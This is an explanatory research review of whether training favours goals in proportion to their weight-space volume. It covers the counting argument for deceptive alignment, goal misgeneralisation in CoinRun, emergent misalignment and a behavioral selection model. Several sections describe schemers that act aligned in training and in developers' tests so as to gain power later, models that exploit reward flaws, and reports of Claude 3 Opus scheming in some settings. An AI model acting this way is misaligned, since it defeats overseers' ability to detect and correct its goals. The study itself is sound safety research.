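| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
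| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With the base network on MNIST, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent over sampling fell from 30.2 points at 30 examples to 13.5 at 600. The gap narrowed in all twelve comparisons between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, it widened in four of the twelve, by amounts that were small compared with the variation between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's own biases dominate when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows.

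The gap remains in every row, and part of the narrowing may come from measuring it in percentage points. On MNIST at 30 examples, the sampled base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by full-batch gradient descent (71.5% against 41.3%). At 600 examples, it made 2.2 times as many (25.0% against 11.5%). The ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell for all three networks, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network. So whether the gap narrows depends on the dataset and on how it is measured.

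A narrower gap in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that trained networks are becoming more typical, and their rarity matters more than their accuracy for deciding whether training selects in proportion to volume. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak of g gets sharper as the training set grows. If κ is the curvature of ln g at the peak, ln g falls by roughly κΔ²/2 at a distance of Δ from it. On MNIST, the base network's gap shrank by a factor of 2.2 between 30 and 600 examples, which makes Δ² about five times smaller. If κ grew more than fivefold, trained networks would be rarer among all perfect solutions at 600 examples than at 30. This is only a rough guide, since the formula holds best near the peak.

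Training-set size may not fully explain the earlier disagreement, because the advantage Yang and colleagues found also depended on network width. Fan and colleagues suggest that when data are scarce, gradient descent misses good solutions because they have small volumes, so training tends to end up in a larger region.

Random sampling can also do better than gradient descent. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too quickly and solidifies as a disordered glass. Networks that generalise took up most of the volume, but gradient descent got stuck among those that don't. An optimiser based on the Wang-Landau method generalised without the delay.

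### What theory says about width and depth

Some recent proofs concern when random sampling should generalise at all, and Pakman and colleagues summarise the basic reason. Suppose that one random network in a million computes exactly the right function, and there are 200 training examples. Guess-and-check will need about a million draws, at most, to find one. A network that gets 10% of examples wrong passes all 200 with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a million networks that bad would produce a false success in fewer than one search in a thousand. The number of examples that guess-and-check needs therefore depends on how rare the right function is, and not directly on how many weights the network has.

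Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider a large network of width W and depth D, and assume that a smaller network of width w and depth d could already explain the data. One can build the small network into the large one in a vast number of ways, because most of the other weights can vary freely. If one draws weights uniformly from all those that fit n training examples, then with high probability the error on new examples is at most about

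wdWD / n,

ignoring logarithms and some constants. Madhow and Wang call uniform sampling the "dumbest possible" learning rule, since it has no preference among networks that fit. They also proved a version in which some training labels are wrong. The network has to memorise those labels, but it can still be mostly right elsewhere. That fits the experiment with randomised labels by Mingard and colleagues, where the Gaussian process made fewer than half as many errors as the trained networks.

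For w = 10, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, the bound is uninformative unless there are more than 10,000 examples, even ignoring the constants. It also gets weaker as the large network gets wider, and a second proof shows that this is a real effect for some models.

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, which theorists often use as a simple stand-in for a neural network. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from partial information by writing it as a product of other tables, which act as layers. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the layers get wider, and they describe this as the first canonical case in which guess-and-check is provably worse than gradient descent.

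A two-by-two table shows why width can hurt. Suppose the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 3 and an unknown number. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the unknown number is 6. A table like this has rank one, the simplest possible structure for a table that isn't all zeros. Now write the table as a product of two random tables joined by k hidden units, so that each entry is a sum,

Mᵢⱼ = (1/√k) Σ AᵢₕBₕⱼ,

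where h runs over the k units and the entries of A and B are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one hidden unit, the table always has rank one, so any draw that matches the three known entries gives 6. As k grows, the central limit theorem makes the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth, and guess-and-check fills it in at random. Gradient descent often favours low-rank solutions in problems like this, so it can still find the 6.

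Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check generalises better as the number of layers increases, and their experiments confirmed that depth and width have opposite effects. A long product of random tables of fixed size tends to stretch one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank one, which helps if the correct table is also simple.

These theorems do not give a general rule for neural networks. Peleg and Hein found that greater depth made guess-and-check perform worse on images and that width made little difference. In Pakman and colleagues' table, the wider network had higher accuracy under random sampling than the base network in five of six cases. Depth and width affect sampling by changing which functions are common, and how they change this depends on the kind of network and the task.

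### From test accuracy to goals

Two training methods can have the same average accuracy and never produce the same function, because many functions are equally accurate. There are about 17 trillion ways to get exactly 90 of 100 test images right. In the coin game with 1,024 policies, one method might produce "go right" half the time and "get the coin" the other half. In the four situations where the coin is on the left, it would get the coin 50% of the time on average. A second method could match that average by always producing a policy that moves left in two of those situations and right in the other two, but it would never produce "go right" or "get the coin".

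Most of these studies compare accuracies, so they can't show whether r(G) is near 1. Mingard and colleagues did compare individual functions, but they treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 images from the same source as the training images. A test like that would count an agent that runs right and one that seeks the coin as the same function, since they differ only where the coin has moved. The method could in principle include unusual inputs, but doubling the number of test inputs roughly squares the number of samples needed.

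The volume hypothesis itself has a related problem. Pakman and colleagues argue that as a basic explanation it is either tautological or ill-defined, because whether a network generalises well depends on which new examples it is tested on. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, a property of the network and its weight distribution. The problem is acute for goals. On levels with the coin in the middle, an agent that runs to the right has generalised perfectly by one standard and failed by another, and the original levels don't determine which standard applies.

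The experiments that compare trained with sampled networks also use training that is far, in scale and kind, from the training at issue in the dispute about scheming. All of them involve supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour also affects what it learns from. Most involve small classifiers, and Pakman and colleagues say they did not aim to model modern large-scale training.

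In most of the image experiments, gradient descent did better on new examples than random sampling did. This doesn't show that gradient descent also favours intended goals, because the new examples came from the same source as the training examples, and a network with an unintended goal can do equally well on such examples. A preference for networks with wide margins between digits could favour either kind of goal, or neither.

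These results do not settle the counting dispute. Hubinger's argument compares the volume of weight settings that produce aligned models with the volume that produces deceptive ones. It predicts the outcome of training only if any bias gradient descent has between the two kinds is too weak to cancel the difference in volume. The experiments with 16 images and with randomised labels show that gradient descent can select networks at rates far from those their volumes would predict. The argument might survive this if the difference in volume were thousands of bits, but nobody has measured it.

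Belrose and Pope rely on the fact that trained networks generalise. If the volume hypothesis explains this, the success of deep learning refutes counting over functions but is compatible with counting over weights, and Belrose and Pope would need evidence that schemers have a small volume. If gradient descent's own biases explain it, they would need evidence that those biases work against schemers. Scherlis and Belrose make a similar qualification, that the simplicity of random networks would explain the simplicity of trained ones if SGD behaves like guess-and-check.

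A small experiment could measure r directly for something closer to a goal, such as the choice between digit and colour in the images that Teney and colleagues used. Guess-and-check could produce thousands of networks that fit the same 16 training images. Comparing the fraction of these networks that use the colour with the fraction of networks trained by gradient descent that do so would give r. None of the sampling studies made this comparison.

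## How agents are trained and which goals they turn out to have

The experiments that compared gradient descent with random sampling trained classifiers on fixed sets of examples, but agents learn under different conditions. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine which situations it meets and which behaviour the reward can strengthen. Habits that form early can determine what the agent tries later. Developers also train large systems in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Any of these differences could move r(G), the factor by which training favours a goal beyond its share of the competence volume, away from 1.

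### Common habits grow faster

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) start from an idealised form of reinforcement learning for language models, which finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. The result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets how heavily training penalises moving away from the starting model. Two answers with equal rewards are multiplied by the same number, so the odds between them stay the same. Training of this sort works as a filter. It removes answers that fail and keeps the mix among those that succeed, which is what r = 1 would mean if the starting model took the place of the random distribution.

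Real training takes small gradient steps, and then the odds do change. Take a policy with one adjustable score per action, and two equally rewarded actions with probabilities π₁ and π₂. The logarithm of the odds between them changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

where V is the policy's current probability of earning the reward. Whichever action the policy already prefers pulls further ahead, because the policy takes it more often and so reinforces it more. Suppose a policy takes one rewarded action 20% of the time, an equally good one 10% of the time, and an unrewarded one 70% of the time. Solving the equations shows that by the time it earns the reward 99% of the time, the odds between the two good actions have grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The filter would have left them at 2 to 1.

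A neural network also uses the same weights in different situations, so what the policy learns in one changes what it does in others. Li, Pandey and Chen measured this in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had to answer 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, a checking program accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer but kept the number of checker errors fixed. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, 2.5% were wrong if every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and 16% if all 64 had the same one.

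The reason is that each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to give it on every problem, and each problem that rejects it makes the network less likely to. If only one problem accepts a wrong answer, the other 63 push the network away from it. The effect disappeared when Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own weights.

The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the share fell in five of them. With a learning rate three times as large, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average. The mix of rewarded behaviour therefore depended on the learning rate, which no measurement of volume includes. These are shares of one model's answers, not of goals among many trained models, but they show that equal reward does not keep the starting proportions fixed.

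### How much does the path matter?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger calls the larger issue path dependence. It is high if runs of the same training process can produce very different models, depending on what each happens to learn along the way, and low if they all converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on. His comparison of goals by description length applies to the case of low path dependence.

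Under high path dependence, Hubinger would instead ask how many separate changes a given kind of model requires and how much each one improves performance. Gradient descent follows the steepest improvement available, so training can produce a rarer goal instead of one with a large volume if the first steps towards the latter bring no benefit. As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking and Mingard and colleagues' finding that trained and sampled networks agree. For high path dependence, he cites language models that generalise differently after nearly identical training, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail with the same setup. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but accepts that the truth may lie in between.

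Newer studies of language models support both views, depending on what they measure. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeated the pretraining of small language models at five sizes, with ten random seeds per size. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Training went much the same way each time, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions became similar early in training, diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest ones.

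Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that for some abilities, training runs split into two groups, one that does well and one that does badly, with few in between. One example is applying a rule to longer inputs than those in training. Models can therefore agree closely on ordinary text and still differ in how they extend a rule. Goals seem more like rule extension in this respect, since different goals can lead to the same behavior throughout training.

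Unlike a classifier, a policy that chooses its own data can avoid some training examples, so an early accident can also become permanent. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, imagine an AI that tries to cheat on a task early in training, gets caught a few times and stops. It therefore never discovers a subtler version of the cheat that would earn more reward than honest work.

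### Equal scores and different generalisation

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known evidence that equally competent models can generalise differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer.

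Every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples like those in training. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to catch the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

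Scores varied much less elsewhere. When the first sentence was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers"), all 100 models scored between 0% and 4%, so they nearly always made the same mistake. Training produced both shared tendencies and real variation, mostly between relying on the shortcut and making some use of grammar. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the models that relied on the shortcut and those that didn't lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by networks with higher loss. One would expect this if small early differences had led the runs to different solutions.

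Changing the training method can also change a model in ways its score doesn't show. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights using either GRPO, a gradient-based method, or an evolution strategy, which doesn't use gradients. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 74.5% with GRPO and to 75.1% with 100 rounds of the evolution strategy. But the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 times as far, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. Models on the straight line between the two solutions still did the task well, so this time there was no barrier between them.

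Hoy and colleagues explain this by noting that most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, and that the evolution strategy drifts at random along them. For a random walk, the expected squared distance from the start is

α²Td / N,

where α is the step size, T the number of rounds, d the number of weights and N the number of perturbations per round. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the distance comes to about 87, and they measured 87.3. Nearly all of the movement was therefore noise that didn't matter for the task. GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged.

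The noise can affect abilities outside the training tasks. After training on four tasks in a row, the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. The evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) attributes lost abilities to the large weight changes, whereas *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that overfitting explains the losses better.

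Ba and colleagues also found a drawback of gradient training. They let models try each problem up to 32 times and counted how often at least one attempt was right. After GRPO training on grade-school word problems, models did worse than before training in 15 of 18 comparisons, with both 16 and 32 attempts, although they usually did better on a single attempt. The evolution strategy improved both on average. The decline under GRPO fits the calculation with two equally rewarded actions, where training concentrates on whichever action is already more common.

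Most of this concerns skills, but Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing dispositions in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They report that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, while models trained with the evolution strategy behaved reasonably without one. If that holds more widely, the two methods have different values of r for the same unwanted behaviour.

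### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran what is still the clearest experiment on the goals agents learn. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, each with a coin at the end. When they put the coin in random places instead, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the failure rate has to be compared with a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the changed levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept running past it, so the small difference may come just from its skill at staying alive.

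Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agents had. If the agents had been trying to reach the wall, they should have stopped there even when they could walk through it. In all 114 cases where an agent reached such a wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic, a part of the same network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The two parts of the network had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

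Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further. With 2% of levels changed, an agent that runs right and misses the coin in about 41% of those levels, as in the replication, loses only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

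A little variety in training isn't always enough, though. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a somewhat larger area around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

These results are evidence against the idea that training picks evenly among all the policies that fit. An enormous number of strange rules would have earned full reward on the original levels, but agents trained with different random seeds consistently learned the same simple one. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. At least in these games, trained agents mostly pursue a few simple features. Unintended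 goals were likely because one of them was easy to learn, and the number of possible unintended goals seems to have had little effect.

The experiments don't show why "go right" was easier to learn. It may fill more of the competence volume, or gradient descent may favour it for other reasons. Distinguishing these explanations would require sampling competent agents at random. Langosco and colleagues suggest that stand-in goals tend to involve simpler features than the reward or to come up more often. For example, agents trained to open chests with keys in one game learned to collect far more keys than they could use.

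The coin experiment also provides little evidence about scheming. Each agent saw only the current screen image and had no memory, so it could hardly have planned around its own training. Moving the coin exposed the agent's goal because the agent did not recognize that it was being tested. A schemer would go for the coin wherever it was, as long as it believed this would help it gain power later. Hubinger's argument is therefore limited to models that always get the coin.

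### Narrow harm and general malice

In language models, researchers can compare two dispositions that fit the same data. In the work on narrow and emergent misalignment described earlier, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice in one field, such as medicine. A model could fit that data by being malicious in general or by doing harm only in that field, and they found that general malice was the more stable and efficient solution.

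When the team calls the general solution more efficient, they are referring to the weight norm, the overall size of the change to the weights. The general solution fits the bad advice as well as the narrow one with a smaller change. Both this and its greater robustness to perturbation bear on volume. Under a normal distribution centred on the model's weights before this training, the density at distance D is proportional to

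e^(−D²/2σ²).

A solution at 3σ lies where the density is about 33 times as high as at 4σ. A solution's robustness to perturbation indicates how far the region around it extends. The volume near a solution depends on both density and extent, and here both are greater for general malice.

Still, perturbing two solutions in a few chosen directions can suggest which region is larger, but not by how much. In high dimensions, small differences in robustness can mean huge differences in volume. For example, a region that is 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume. The comparison also leaves out every other way of fitting the same advice.

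If general malice does fill more of the nearby space, earlier training is probably the reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding such activity to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Fine-tuning seems to use a character the model had already learned to represent.

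Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the whole model switches to an evil persona. For twelve combinations of model and dataset, they measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment from medical advice and from insecure code were practically unrelated.

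The two accounts disagree about personas, but both imply that the starting model largely determines how far a narrow lesson generalizes. If Li, Dai and colleagues are right, "general malice" may also cover several different dispositions, so its share would depend on how one groups them. The effect may also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models, but that the apparent fix was largely due to the length of the answers. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

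### Selection and a prior over motivations

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model offers a way to fit these influences together. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. They define a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. A motivation need not be a long-term goal or a separate part of the network, so even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code counts.

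To predict how strongly training selects for a motivation, they trace how the AI's actions lead to reward, and how reward leads to influence over the AI's behaviour once developers deploy it. Three sorts of motivation do as well as possible in the simplest version:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward itself, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- Schemers pursue something that being selected would help to bring about, such as long-term power.
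- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives that together happen to produce the most rewarded behaviour.

An AI with the motivations that developers want may score slightly lower in training than some others. For example, an AI that only wants to write correct code loses points whenever a faulty test rewards wrong code.

Selection doesn't favour one motivation over another when both earn the same reward, so the model also needs a prior, an estimate of how likely each motivation is apart from selection. Mallen and Shlegeris note that pretraining favours some characters over others, and that simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motive can cover every situation. They add that the counting argument favours schemers while a preference for speed works against them, for the same reasons as in Hubinger's argument. They compare this procedure to Bayesian inference and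 would treat the outcome as a draw from the resulting distribution, not as whichever motivation earns the most reward.

The filter formula shows how the two parts could combine. If motivations behaved like the answers in that formula, the odds between two of them would be

odds after training = odds before training × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β).

With β = 0.01, a difference in reward of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward motivation by e⁵, or about 148. That is enough to overcome a prior that favours the other motivation by 100 to 1. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value.

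A volume estimate would give the odds of each motivation before training. It would measure the fraction of the weight space around the pretrained model that has each motivation, because reinforcement learning starts there and, as Mallen and Shlegeris note, current models still behave much like their pretrained versions afterwards. The estimate would replace both the simplicity and the counting considerations, which are informal attempts to judge the same quantity. Adding them up as separate points in favour of schemers risks counting one advantage twice. The estimate would not replace the selection term, and it would leave out the effects of step size and shared weights that Li, Pandey and Chen measured.

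Developers also test models and change the training when they dislike the results, which adds another round of selection. For instance, they might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept and reveal its goal, while a schemer would have a reason to refuse. Such tests shrink the set of acceptable policies, as adding a situation with the coin on the left did in the example with 1,024 policies, but they may remove reward-seekers and leave competent schemers.

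Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that strong path dependence would make their model much less useful, because each update would depend on the patterns already present. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model's most important omission is reflection, since an AI that thinks about its own motives might change them in ways that reward never selected for.

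### What current agents seem to want

Researchers have done little direct measurement of current agents' motives. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) describes an AI that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work careless and prone to gaming the measure of success. The post calls this somewhat similar to the present situation. This comparison is an informed judgement about behaviour. The behavioral selection model would count such a mixture of drives as a kludge.

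Some motives appear only in certain contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris cite findings that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and its own harmlessness in others, but rarely schemed in general. Giving the model's goal a single label would hide this variation, as would estimating how common a goal is from only one kind of test.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that found a similar split. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward became misaligned more broadly. Standard alignment training then made them behave safely in chat-like conversations, but not when they worked as agents. The researchers could prevent the broader misalignment by first training the models on documents that broke the association between exploiting rewards and being bad, so that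 learning to cheat gave the models a different disposition.
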